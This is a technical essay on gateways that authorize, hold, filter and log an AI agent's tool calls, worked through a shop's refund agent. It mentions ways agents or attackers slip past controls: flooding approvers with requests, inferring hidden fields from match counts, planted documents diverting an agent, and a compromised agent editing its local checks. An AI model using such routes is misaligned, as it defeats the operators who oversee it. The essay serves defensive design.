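In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a refused agent is told only that the call failed, without policy names or internal reasons. When Tuskira's gateway refuses a call, it returns an error, logs the refusal and doesn't forward the call to the back end. The agent's tool list may already leave out tools it isn't allowed to use, but the gateway checks again on each call, so it still refuses an agent that someone has persuaded to use a hidden tool.

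The gateway gives so little detail because the error goes into the model's context, where an attacker who controls the conversation may be able to extract it. An attacker who saw "refunds above $200 need approval from the finance group" would know which amount to try next. Even with bare refusals, an attacker can find a limit by trying different amounts.

The disadvantage is that an honest agent can't tell a policy limit from a broken payment system, so it may retry a call that will never succeed. The shop's developers have partly avoided this by putting the limit in the agent's prompt. The refund limit isn't much of a secret anyway, though a rule that flags suspected fraud would be.

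### Holding a call for approval

Suppose the shop now wants a manager to approve any refund above $100. A fixed threshold like this is the simplest way to choose which calls to hold. Muruaga instead scores each action *a* as *I(a)* = *w*<sub>ρ</sub>ρ(*a*) + *w*<sub>β</sub>*Bl*(*a*) + *w*<sub>σ</sub>*Se*(*a*), a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive its data is. The gateway requires approval when the score exceeds a threshold. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the protection depends on how well they choose.

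In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the $150 refund would go through these steps:

1. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, computes a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes) and stores both.
2. It gives the agent an approval number and a pending status, with nothing that could be used to approve the call.
3. It shows the manager a card that it has built from the stored call.
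4. The manager approves, and her phone signs a message that includes the digest.
5. The agent retries with the approval number, and the gateway runs the stored call once.

If the agent's final call has different arguments from the ones the manager approved, the gateway refuses to run it. Without this check, the manager could approve $150 on order A-1042 and the gateway could execute $190 on another order. European payment rules tie a customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee for the same reason.

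Many agent frameworks lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and in the other four, what ran could be changed after approval. In five mechanisms, an approved call could run twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the agent's run. These results describe the frameworks' built-in mechanisms, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

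The stored call also has to be complete. Millstone and colleagues require it to include every part the policy might depend on and a deadline after which the gateway refuses the call. Their public prototype leaves out query parameters and headers and never runs a held call, so it is evidence only that a gateway can stop a call and wait. In their design, an approval can't override a refusal by the data's owner.

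The payment system may fail after a manager approves a refund. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, each approval permits one use of one exact call, and a failed call still uses it up. The manager then has to approve the refund again, which is inconvenient, but reusing the approval could pay the customer twice, because the payment may have gone through even if the connection failed. A payment system that recognises repeated requests by a unique number would also guard against paying twice.

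Whoever approves the call needs an accurate description of it. In a test with 15 language models acting as approvers, Kodathala and colleagues found that the models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers did not test human approvers. In simulations of a human approver, an agent that flooded the approver with requests still got a request approved 45% to 60% of the time, despite the gateway's limits on pending requests. A shop that holds every refund above $100 should therefore check how many requests its manager receives in a day.

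### Forwarding the call

After the gateway allows the refund, it attaches the payment system's credential, which the agent never holds, and forwards the call. Tuskira's gateway fetches the credential from an encrypted store at this point, so someone who steals the agent's configuration file doesn't get the credential.

The credential also limits the damage an earlier mistake can do. In Millstone and colleagues' notation, any exchange that takes place must be in both 𝒯(*C*), the set of exchanges that credential *C* permits, and 𝒯(Π), the set that the plan permits. If the payment company lets the shop issue a credential that covers only refunds, a faulty connector can't turn a refund into a transfer to a new account. Many shops will give the gateway a single powerful key for convenience. Then the policy is the only limit, and anyone who breaks into the gateway can use every key it stores.

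### Filtering the response

The payment system may reply with a refund number, the customer's address and part of a card number. The agent needs only the refund number, so the gateway has to remove the rest before the model reads the reply. Otherwise, a later `send_message` call could send anything in the model's context outside the shop, including the address and card digits.

The prototype first removes whole records that the agent may not see, then removes fields, then masks sensitive text in the remaining fields, and finally cleans up the surrounding parts of the reply. The order matters because removing fields first might delete the customer number that the prototype needs to determine which orders to keep.

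To remove a field, the gateway needs a description of the reply's structure, and few tools supply one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone at the shop would have to write the description and update it whenever the tool changes.

Removing a field guarantees only that its value is absent from that reply. Masking strings that match a pattern, such as that of a card number, will miss some cases. Match counts can also reveal hidden values. In one trial, an agent couldn't see customers' email addresses but could still search by them. It tried one fragment after another and reported how many records matched, which disclosed some of the hidden information. An operator could forbid searches on hidden fields, but the gateway's own filters may need those fields.

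### Writing the record

The log entry should contain the agent's name, the typed call, the policy version and the decision. In Muruaga's design, the gateway writes the entry before forwarding the call and refuses the call if it can't reach the log. Each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so nobody can change or delete an entry in the middle without breaking the chain. Deleting the most recent entries doesn't break the chain, so the operator should regularly publish the latest digest somewhere else.

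A log entry written before the refund shows that the gateway allowed it, but not that the customer received the money. The shop needs another entry recording the outcome to settle a dispute or keep an accurate daily total.

A log can also contain too much. By default, Tuskira's demonstration set-up stores the full text of model requests and replies, up to 1 MiB each. For the refund agent, this would put customers' messages and addresses into a second database, which may have weaker access rules than the first.

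### Where to put the decision point

The gateway can evaluate policy itself or ask a separate service, as Google's does. Most published timings come from prototypes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), Muruaga, and Kodathala and colleagues all timed local decisions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) measured how decision time grows with the number of policies, always placing the matching policy last so that the software had to read them all. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) timed both a local version and a remote service on Cloudflare's network.

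| Test | Where the decision ran | Median | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ*, with two encrypted database writes | Gateway | 0.006–0.030 ms (range) | – |
| Kodathala and colleagues, policy evaluation only | Gateway | 0.036 ms | – |
| Muruaga, all six checks | Local | 0.05 ms | 0.24 ms (99th percentile) |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, 1,000 policies | Local | 3.1 ms | – |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, 5,000 policies | Local | 17.2 ms | 108 ms (95th percentile) |
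| *Before the Tool Call*, remote service | Remote | 53–54 ms | 71–77 ms (99th percentile) |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local version | Local | 174 ms | 358 ms (99th percentile) |

The remote figure leaves out the network trip between the gateway and the service, so the real delay would be longer. The local version in the same test was slower still because running a separate Python process added overhead, which shows that the software's design can affect delay more than its location does.

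These delays are short compared with the rest of an agent's work. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 seconds for calls to two public web services that stood in for tools. A 53 ms decision adds about 1% to the two combined. The client was far from the model's servers, and deployed agents wait less, so their share is probably somewhat higher.

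More elaborate checks could add delay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a policy that considers the task and the origin of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to evaluate, in sessions with up to hundreds of calls. Skipping checks on low-risk calls, reusing earlier decisions or checking calls in batches would save time, but the paper warns that each leaves openings for an attacker.

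*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for putting the decision point in the agent's own process or a companion one, to avoid a network trip for each check. Its prototype made decisions in single-digit microseconds. But a compromised agent may be able to change a decision point on its own machine, which is also a weakness of A2AS's built-in checks. Deciding at the gateway keeps the policy out of the agent's reach, and it adds almost no delay because calls already have to travel there.

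A remote decision service can also fail. If it and the gateway each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a call that needs both gets through about 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime rises from about 43 minutes a month to 86. During an outage of the decision service, the gateway must refuse refunds or allow them unchecked, unless it can use a cached policy. The benefit of a remote service is that the shop can change the rules for all its gateways in one place.

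The $1,000 daily limit is difficult to enforce with local checks alone. If the shop runs four copies of the gateway and each keeps its own total, the agent could refund up to $4,000 in a day. The copies need a shared total, so every refund requires a network request to the counter that stores it, even if the gateway evaluates all the other rules itself.

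## Turning a commitment into a rule the gateway can check

The gateway can only evaluate written rules, so the shop first has to translate the refund agent's four commitments into rules. The rule for the $200 limit is a few lines long. The other three commitments need information that isn't in the call, and no gateway rule exactly matches the commitment about customer data.

### The $200 limit

Engineers usually write such rules in a policy language, a small programming language for access decisions. Two common ones are Rego, which Open Policy Agent evaluates, and Cedar, which Amazon developed. In Cedar, the limit could look like this:

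```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 20000
};
```

The part in round brackets names the agent and the action but puts no condition on `resource`, so the rule covers every order. The `when` clause compares one argument of the call with the limit in cents. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, so blocking a $240 refund doesn't require a separate rule.

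The way an engineer writes the rule affects what happens when a call lacks data the rule needs. If a call arrives without an amount, Cedar can't evaluate the condition and skips the rule. Then no rule permits the refund, so Cedar denies it, which is the safe result. If the engineer had instead permitted all refunds and added a `forbid` rule for amounts above 20,000, Cedar would skip the `forbid` rule and the refund would go through. Cedar can check rules against a description of the expected data before anyone deploys them, which should catch this mistake.

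The rule above also doesn't quite match the commitment. The developers promised to refund at most $200 per order, but the rule allows two $150 refunds on the same order. The gateway could check a per-refund limit from the refund amount alone, but for a per-order limit it also has to supply the sum already refunded on the order. The condition then becomes `context.refunded_on_order + context.amount_cents <= 20000`.

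### Rules that need outside data or memory

To check that the agent reads only the customer's own orders, the gateway has to compare the customer's identity with that of the person who placed the order. It already has the first from the login session, but the second is in the shop's order system. The gateway can query that system before allowing `get_order`, or it can let the lookup run and check the order's owner in the reply before passing it to the model. The second option saves a query but works only for reads, because withholding the reply to a refund call doesn't undo the refund.

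A literal translation of the commitment would restrict `get_order` but still let the agent refund a stranger's order. The developers probably assumed that an agent can't refund an order it hasn't read, but `issue_refund` needs only an order number. The shop should apply the same condition to both tools.

The daily limit needs memory. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, distinguishes stateless policies, which use only what comes with the request, from stateful ones, which also read facts that change as agents act. Adapted to the shop, Peng's example of a stateful rule would be:

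```
deny issue_refund when
  refunds.total(agent, 24h) + args.amount > 1000;
```

The commitment didn't specify what "a day" means; the `24h` in the rule makes it a rolling 24-hour window. If it meant a calendar day, the agent could refund $1,000 at 23:50 and another $1,000 at 00:10. A rolling window prevents this, but the agent may then have to refuse a customer in the morning because of refunds it made the previous afternoon. Both readings are defensible, so someone at the shop has to choose between them.

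### The promise about customer data

The agent also promises to send no customer data outside the shop. A rule about `send_message` alone can't enforce this, because whether a message is acceptable depends on what the agent read earlier.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor named FORGE for commitments of this kind. It records the agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph in which each event points to the later events that may depend on it. Policy authors write rules over the graph in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. A simplified version of their main example would suit the shop:

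```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". An event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input, such as an order record, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret. Because this second rule refers to itself, the label follows the data through any number of steps. FORGE denies any action that carries a secret and sends something outside. The original example denies a message only if text from an untrusted source also influenced it.

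`DependsOn` is the difficult part, because FORGE can't determine which parts of its context a model used. It therefore treats each reply as depending on everything in the conversation so far. Once the refund agent has looked up an order, all its later messages carry the label, even one that only gives the shop's opening hours. Palumbo and colleagues accept the extra links because a missing one would mean checking the policy against an incomplete record of what happened. This approach can greatly reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. On one benchmark, the agent completed 33% of harmless tasks under an information-flow policy of this general kind, compared with 63% under rules that examined the origin of individual arguments and 84% without either.

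The commitment itself also needs an exception, because customers are outside the shop and a support agent needs to be able to tell a customer when her lamp will arrive. The rule should permit sending a customer's data to that customer's registered address. The shop must also decide whether couriers and the payment company count as outside.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps as they happen and can only halt the program. Firewalls, reference monitors and gateways that only allow or deny are mechanisms of this kind. Gateways usually refuse a step and let the program try another instead of halting it, but this doesn't let them enforce any more policies.

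Schneider treats a run σ as a sequence of steps and a policy *P* as a condition on the set Σ of all runs that a system can produce. The policy is a "property" if one can check it run by run, so that *P*(Σ) holds exactly when some test *p*(σ) holds for every σ in Σ. A safety property is a property that also meets this condition:

¬*p*(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬*p*(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′

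With a safety property, every violation happens at a definite point in the run and can't be undone afterwards. The daily limit is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the total passes $1,000. Basin (2012) classifies history-based access control generally as a safety property, so a rule can depend on past actions and still be enforceable.

Schneider proved that if a monitor can do nothing but halt a program, it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must decide whether to halt the program using only the steps so far. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before that step. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

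A gateway can't enforce "Every customer whose lamp arrives broken eventually gets a refund." However long a customer has waited, the refund could still come, so no finite run violates the promise. The gateway can stop the agent from closing the case before it issues the refund, but it can't make the agent issue one. It also can't enforce some safety properties. A promise to answer within an hour is broken at a definite moment, but blocking calls doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

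### Monitors that edit

A gateway can also hold or change calls, which makes it more powerful than Schneider's monitors. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors they called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

Suppose the shop requires every refund to come with a confirmation message to the customer. When the agent requests a refund, the run doesn't yet satisfy the rule, but it will if the agent then sends the message. A monitor that can only halt the run must either refuse the refund or let it through and risk the message never being sent. An edit automaton can suppress the refund, report to the agent that the refund succeeded, and release the refund and the message together only if the agent sends the message.

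Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These properties include all safety properties, as well as rules about complete transactions, such as the one pairing refunds with messages.

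The technique depends on pretending that an action has happened, and this often fails for agents. The refund agent may need the refund number from the payment system to write its message, and the gateway can't invent one. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action if it lacks the necessary keys, but this is less of a problem for a gateway that holds the shop's credentials.

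### Why secrecy is harder

Editing doesn't solve the problem with customer data. Suppose the agent books couriers by sending "standard" or "insured", and chooses "insured" for orders worth more than $500. The courier learns whether the order is worth more than $500, although neither word is customer data. A record of one run in which the agent sent "insured" isn't enough to show the leak, because an agent that insures every order would produce the same record and reveal nothing about the order's value. To find the leak, someone has to compare runs that differ only in the value of the order.

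Noninterference requires that changing the secret data not change what outsiders observe. It is a condition on the whole set of runs, so it isn't a property in Schneider's sense, and a monitor that watches one run at a time can't enforce exactly that condition. Blocking calls can even create a leak, because removing runs from a set that meets the requirement can leave a set that doesn't. If the gateway refused bookings only for orders above $500, the courier could learn about an order's value from the missing booking.

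The usual answer is to enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file, which takes one bit of memory to enforce. The shop's equivalent would forbid outside messages after an order lookup. That rule is a safety property and is enforceable, but it would stop the agent from answering most customers. It also works only if the developers have identified every way the agent can send information outside the shop. For example, a free-text note on a refund might reach the customer's bank.

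### Calls without reasons

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step. A gateway receives calls, and a call doesn't include the reason for it. If the shop's rule were "refund only damaged goods", the gateway would have an order number and an amount, but no evidence of whether the lamp was damaged. The developers could add a `reason` argument, but the model would fill it in. FORGE can check more because it runs inside the agent's framework and also records the conversation. In a test with an airline's customer-service rules, it derived the reason for a cancellation from what the customer had written. In the shop's case, such a monitor could still check only that the customer claimed the lamp was broken.

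The gateway's memory has the same gap. If a member of staff issues a $300 refund from the payment company's website, the gateway's daily total doesn't include it. If the commitment's $1,000 limit was meant for the whole shop and not just the agent, that refund counts towards it, and the total has to come from the payment system's records.

### Two refunds at once

A correct rule with a correct total can still fail if two calls arrive together. Suppose the agent has refunded $900 today and is handling two conversations:

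1. The gateway receives a $100 refund on order A-1042, reads the total of $900, and allows the refund because the new total would be $1,000.
2. Before that payment is recorded, the gateway receives a $100 refund on another order. It also reads $900 and allows the refund.
3. Both payments go through, and the total is $1,100.

Peng calls this stale authorization. Here only the total has changed, but a policy change can also make a permission stale. The order database won't necessarily prevent the problem, since the two refunds change different orders.

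The gateway therefore has to process competing refunds one at a time. A single lock around all the agents' actions would do this, but refunds would then also wait for unrelated work. A developer could instead enforce the limit with a database transaction in the refund code, but this would bury the policy in the code.

Peng's system, MasuGate, keeps the policy separate and locks only what it has to. Whoever runs the refund system declares which shared facts each rule may read and which facts each action reads or changes. For the shop, the declarations for both the daily-limit rule and `issue_refund` would include a fact such as `daily-refunds`. When a refund arrives, MasuGate locks that name, reads the total, evaluates the rule, records the refund and releases the lock. The second refund waits for the lock. By then the total is $1,000, so MasuGate refuses it.

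MasuGate guarantees that the results are the same as if the actions had run one at a time in some order, each checked against the state immediately before it. This holds only if the declared names cover everything the rules and actions depend on, and if every change to the total goes through MasuGate.

Peng tested this with 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. Cedar, which received the running total with each request, let through about 81 on average. It evaluated every request correctly, but the totals it received were out of date. MasuGate, the single lock and the hand-written transaction each let through exactly 50.

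To measure the overhead, Peng ran 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 separate budgets. The table gives the results in transfers per second, two of them calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Time each transfer takes inside the lock | MasuGate | Hand-written transaction | Single lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 88.9 | 88.8 | about 102 |
| 10 ms | 86.4 | about 93 | 52.7 |

MasuGate was about 13% slower than a single lock when the work was instantaneous, and 64% faster when each transfer took 10 ms, because transfers on different budgets could overlap. The shop wouldn't get that speedup, because its daily limit is a single total and all its refunds would queue for the same lock. An agent limited to $1,000 a day won't make enough refunds for the queueing to matter.

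Holding a refund for a manager's approval lengthens the gap between the check and the payment from milliseconds to minutes or hours. MasuGate can check the total again after the manager approves, but by then other refunds may have used up the money. It can also reserve the $100 when it sends the request to the manager and release it if she declines. In Peng's test, other transfers had invalidated every approval by the second check, but all the approvals remained valid when the money was reserved. However, the gateway may turn away another customer because it has reserved money for a refund that the manager later rejects.

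These experiments changed records in a single database, but the shop's refunds go through an outside payment company, which can't take part in the shop's database transaction. Peng suggests reserving the money first, sending the payment with a unique number so that a retry can't pay twice, and then confirming or releasing the reservation, but leaves designing and testing this to future work.

The shop could probably enforce a single daily limit with a counter that checks the total and adds to it in one step. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has such a counter for agents' daily costs, and in Peng's simulated purchasing workflow nobody exceeded that limit. But the same runs overspent a team budget and oversold an item, because the counter didn't cover either. MasuGate is more useful when several rules depend on the same changing facts and the rules change often. Five policy changes required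 edits to 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code in MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version.

### Letting a model judge

An operator can also leave the rule in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. Google offers this for its Agent Gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an administrator writes a rule of up to 5,000 characters in plain English and applies it to a whole agent or to chosen tools. An engine examines each tool call the agent proposes, returns "allow" or "deny", and logs a rationale. By default, it also checks that the call matches what the user asked for, so it can deny a call that breaks no written rule.

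Using a judge suits commitments that depend on what a message means. A judge could distinguish a message that paraphrases a customer's address from a harmless reply about opening hours, whereas FORGE's labels treat both alike. The shop also gets a working rule without hiring someone who can write Datalog.

A fixed rule always checks the $200 limit correctly, while a model judge adds cost and uncertainty. In Google's sample log entry, the engine used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund, partly because the order number had an acceptable length, which one line of code could check. A judge that reads a single conversation also can't add up the refunds made in others. The documentation gives no figures for accuracy or delay.

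The judge may also have to read text that an attacker wrote, which weakens the main argument for checking outside the agent. Comparing a call with the user's request helps when a planted document has diverted the agent. It helps less when the user is the attacker, because a call for $240 matches the request of a customer who demanded $240. Unless the administrator writes a separate denial message, the user sees the engine's rationale, so an attacker may learn from the refusal what rule they have to get round.

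The engine also can't check streamed replies from the agent's model, and it gives no verdict if the agent calls its model at an address the administrator's configuration doesn't cover.

### Using a model to write the rule

A model can instead help write a fixed rule before the agent runs. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a request in prose and a description of the agent. A language model writes a Python function that will make the decisions, and formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, generates tests, and passes the function to a program verifier. The verifier tries to prove {*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}, which means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises its work,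 up to a fixed number of attempts.

VeriGuard still uses a model while the agent is running, to read the agent's data and fill in the function's arguments before the function decides. If the model reads $240 as $24, the verified function will approve the refund. Using a model makes sense for agents that act through unstructured text, but the shop doesn't need one for `issue_refund`, where the amount is already a separate field.

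Miculicich and colleagues also tested a model judge that received the same information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both approaches stopped every attack in the benchmark, but the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the judge. The fixed rules may not explain the whole difference, because VeriGuard's score came from a set-up that told the agent which policy it had broken and let it plan again. When VeriGuard only blocked the action, the agent completed 38.1%.

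FORGE can also start from prose, which an ordinary language model translates into Datalog. The decision at run time is then usually mechanical, though a policy author can write a rule that calls a classifier. Datalog always reaches an answer, and in the airline test the monitor's median decision took 0.19 ms with 32 agents running at once. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a rolling daily limit requires extra bookkeeping. Before deciding on a call, FORGE waits only for events that could have influenced it. A simultaneous refund in another conversation isn't one of them, so FORGE on its own probably wouldn't prevent the $1,100 total.

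### Where translation goes wrong

Palumbo and colleagues say that a translating model can omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement in the prose has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Automatic analysis of the finished rules can also find contradictions and redundancies.

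These checks would catch a missing daily limit. They are less likely to catch the error in the $200 rule, because the requirement and the rule are matched to each other even though the rule says "per refund" instead of "per order". A formal proof doesn't help if the conditions it checks contain the same misreading. VeriGuard could prove that a function never approves more than $200 in one call, and the agent could still refund $300 on one order by calling it twice. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the user's check of the generated conditions. When no user is available, VeriGuard picks the most plausible reading itself.

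People make the same mistakes when they write rules by hand, so the shop should test its rules on cases where different readings of the commitment give different results. Two $150 refunds on one order would expose the first error, and refunds on either side of midnight would show which kind of day the rule uses. The person who made the commitment should decide the expected answers, because an engineer who has misread the text will build the same misreading into the tests.

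The shop can then try the rules on real traffic in a dry-run mode, which Google's engine also offers. Rules that are too strict are easy to find because the log shows refusals of ordinary requests, but rules that are too loose are harder to notice because their mistakes are logged as normal approvals.

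## Combining the operator's policy with the agent's declaration

Suppose the shop's finance manager, who is responsible for the payment system, lets agents refund up to $500 per order. The refund agent's developers have declared a limit of $200. Only the manager's limit allows a $300 refund, so the gateway needs a way to combine the two limits. This method also determines what someone can achieve by changing the declaration.

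### Four ways to use a declaration

The manager's $500 limit is the most that policy allows, whatever the agent declares. A gateway can ignore the declaration, treat it as a request that someone has to approve, use it to lower the limit, or grant access based on the declaration alone.

| Use of the declaration | Limit when the agent declares $200 | Limit after someone changes that to $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
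| Ignore it | $500 | $500 |
| Treat it as a request | $200, once the manager approves | $200, unless the manager approves the change |
| Let it narrow the ceiling | $200 | $500 |
| Let it grant access | $200 | $2,000 |

The gateway in *aiAuthZ* takes the first approach and decides each call by a policy that the agent can neither read nor modify. A false declaration therefore cannot change the gateway's decisions, although it may still mislead a person who reads it. The disadvantage is that the refund agent can refund $300 more per order than its developers think it needs to.

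*SkillSentry* (2026) is a method for testing agents' add-on skills before deployment. It works out what a skill may do from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the deployment policy. It counts a requested permission as allowed only if the advertised task needs it, so requesting a permission isn't enough to get it. A false description might still get a skill access it shouldn't have, because a skill described as a password manager has a plausible reason to read passwords.

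Letting a declaration grant access is the riskiest way to use it. For example, a gateway might skip approval for any tool declared read-only. *ToolContractGate* (2026), which checks tool calls against stored descriptions of the tools, acknowledges that calls can still pass the check if a tool's back end starts writing records while its declaration stays read-only. Granting access this way is reasonable only if whoever controls the declaration could have granted the access anyway.

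Using the agent's declaration to narrow the operator's policy keeps the useful part of what developers know. It is also the only one of these uses of the declaration for which there is a detailed proof in the literature of what a false declaration can't do.

### Owner policy and agent policy

Millstone and colleagues' design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), has two tiers of policy. The person or team responsible for a data source, called the data policy owner, writes an owner policy that applies to every agent using that source. A separate agent policy applies to one registered agent. In the shop, the finance manager would write the owner policy for refunds, and the developers' $200 limit would go into the agent policy.

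The gateway denies every call by default, and only a matching rule in the owner policy can make a call eligible. Either policy can then hold or deny the call. For example, if the agent policy permits exporting the customer list but the owner policy has no rule about exports, the gateway refuses the export.

An engineer or a program still has to translate the declaration into the agent policy. If an engineer copies the limit by hand, a change to the agent card has no effect until she copies the new limit. If a program reads the card, the change takes effect at once. The owner's ceiling applies in both cases.

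### The meet of two policies

OBPE combines the tiers using an operation from order theory called the meet. For two policies *x* and *y*, *x* ≤ *y* means that *y* allows everything *x* allows, so a $200 refund limit is below a $500 one. The meet *x* ∧ *y* is the greatest lower bound, the loosest policy that respects both. For these two limits, it is $200. A $150 limit would also respect both, but it is stricter than either policy requires.

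The meet works differently for each part of a decision:

- **Allow, hold or deny:** the stricter result applies.
- **Numerical limits:** the smaller number applies.
- **Search filters:** a record has to match both.
- **Fields in the reply:** the agent gets only the fields that both policies include.

Millstone and colleagues work through an example in which an agent lists records. In a similar case at the shop, the owner policy might let agents list orders and see the order number, status and delivery address. The agent policy might restrict the list to the current customer, return at most 100 orders, and include the order number, status and card details. With both policies in force, the agent would see the number and status of up to 100 of that customer's orders. It wouldn't see the address, which the agent policy leaves out, or the card details, which the owner policy doesn't allow.

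The order in which the gateway reads the rules doesn't affect the result, because *x* ∧ *y* = *y* ∧ *x* and (*x* ∧ *y*) ∧ *z* = *x* ∧ (*y* ∧ *z*). Duplicate rules don't affect it either, since *x* ∧ *x* = *x*. An engineer can therefore reorder these rules or remove duplicates without accidentally changing what an agent may do. Rules that mask patterns in free text have no meet, because two masks may overlap and the result can depend on which one runs first. OBPE therefore runs them in a fixed sequence.

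### Why the agent policy can't widen access

Once the owner policy has made a call eligible, each part of the decision starts with no added restriction, written ⊤. The gateway then combines it with the restrictions *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub> from both policies:

*M* = ⊤ ∧ *r*<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ *r*<sub>n</sub>

If the agent policy adds another restriction *r*, the result is *M* ∧ *r*. A meet is never above either of the things it combines, so *M* ∧ *r* ≤ *M*. The only step that gives an agent more access is the one from default denial to eligibility, and the agent policy can't take that step. It follows that

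𝒯(Π<sub>S,A</sub>) ⊆ 𝒯(Π<sub>S</sub>)

where 𝒯(Π<sub>S</sub>) is the set of exchanges possible under the owner policy alone, and 𝒯(Π<sub>S,A</sub>) is the set possible under both.

The agent's refund limit is the lower of the operator's $500 and the agent's declared $200, so it is $200 per order. If someone changes the declaration to $2,000, the limit rises by $300 to the operator's $500. Deleting the declaration has the same effect, because a missing agent policy adds no restriction. A shop that wants every agent to have its own limit should refuse calls from agents with no registered policy. An attacker could also stop all the agent's refunds by changing the declaration to $0, so the shop should control who can edit it.

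### What the proof assumes

Millstone and colleagues state five conditions for their results:

- The platform supplies the agent's identity, and every relevant call and reply passes through the gateway.
- The gateway denies any call that no owner rule permits, and comparisons between policies hold everything else constant, including the credential and the description of the back end.
- Each operation keeps its meaning, so that joining two filters returns only records that match both.
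- When the gateway alters a write, it does so only in a direction known to be stricter.
- Outside facts, such as the day's refund total, stay fixed during a decision, and the gateway resumes a held call only with safeguards against changed or repeated calls.

A new `permit` rule in the same policy is not a restriction, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Suppose the finance manager wants to lower the refund limit for new customers to $100. If she keeps her $500 rule and adds one that permits refunds up to $100 for new customers, their limit doesn't change, because the $500 rule still matches them and one matching `permit` is enough. To lower the limit, she needs to add the exception to the original rule or write a `forbid` rule.

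The proof also compares what the policies allow, which can differ from what a particular request returns. If a search of all orders returns only the first 100, a customer's order may not be among them. Adding a filter for that customer can make the order appear, but the owner policy already allowed the agent to see it.

A proof about the model doesn't establish that the software follows the model. Millstone and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into their prototype, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour. Tests like these wouldn't catch a mistaken ceiling. If the finance manager types $5,000 when she means $500, an agent that declares a $2,000 limit gets that limit instead of $500.

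### Handing work to another agent

The same operation can limit what happens when one agent passes work to another. In Muruaga's design, each agent has a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), consisting of permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and prohibited combinations of actions. The meet of two scopes is

*S*<sub>1</sub> ⊓ *S*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>)

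Permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate. At each hand-over, the gateway takes the meet of the delegating agent's scope and the receiving agent's role.

Suppose the refund agent passes a complicated case to a claims agent. The refund agent may read orders, issue refunds and send messages, and the claims agent's role allows it to read orders, issue refunds and export records. While working on this case, the claims agent can read orders and issue refunds, but it can't export records because the refund agent had no export permission to pass on.

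Budgets also pass down the chain. If the session allows ten irreversible actions and the refund agent has used seven, the claims agent starts with three. Otherwise an agent could get a fresh budget by delegating.

Muruaga proves that a hand-over never increases an agent's maximum blast radius, meaning the set of resources it can still affect given its scope and its remaining budget for damage. The scope can't widen, and the remaining budget can't grow because its ceiling never rises and the amount already used never falls. However, the blast radius can stay the same at every step, so an operator who gives each agent a broad role gets little protection from this guarantee. In tests with 99 simulated delegation chains of two to eight hand-overs, the software made the expected decision every time.

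The theorem covers a single chain of delegation, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that delegation also branches and merges. If the refund agent starts two claims agents at once and each inherits the same three remaining actions, they could use six between them. Each chain would satisfy the theorem, but the session would exceed its budget of ten. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep one count for the whole session.

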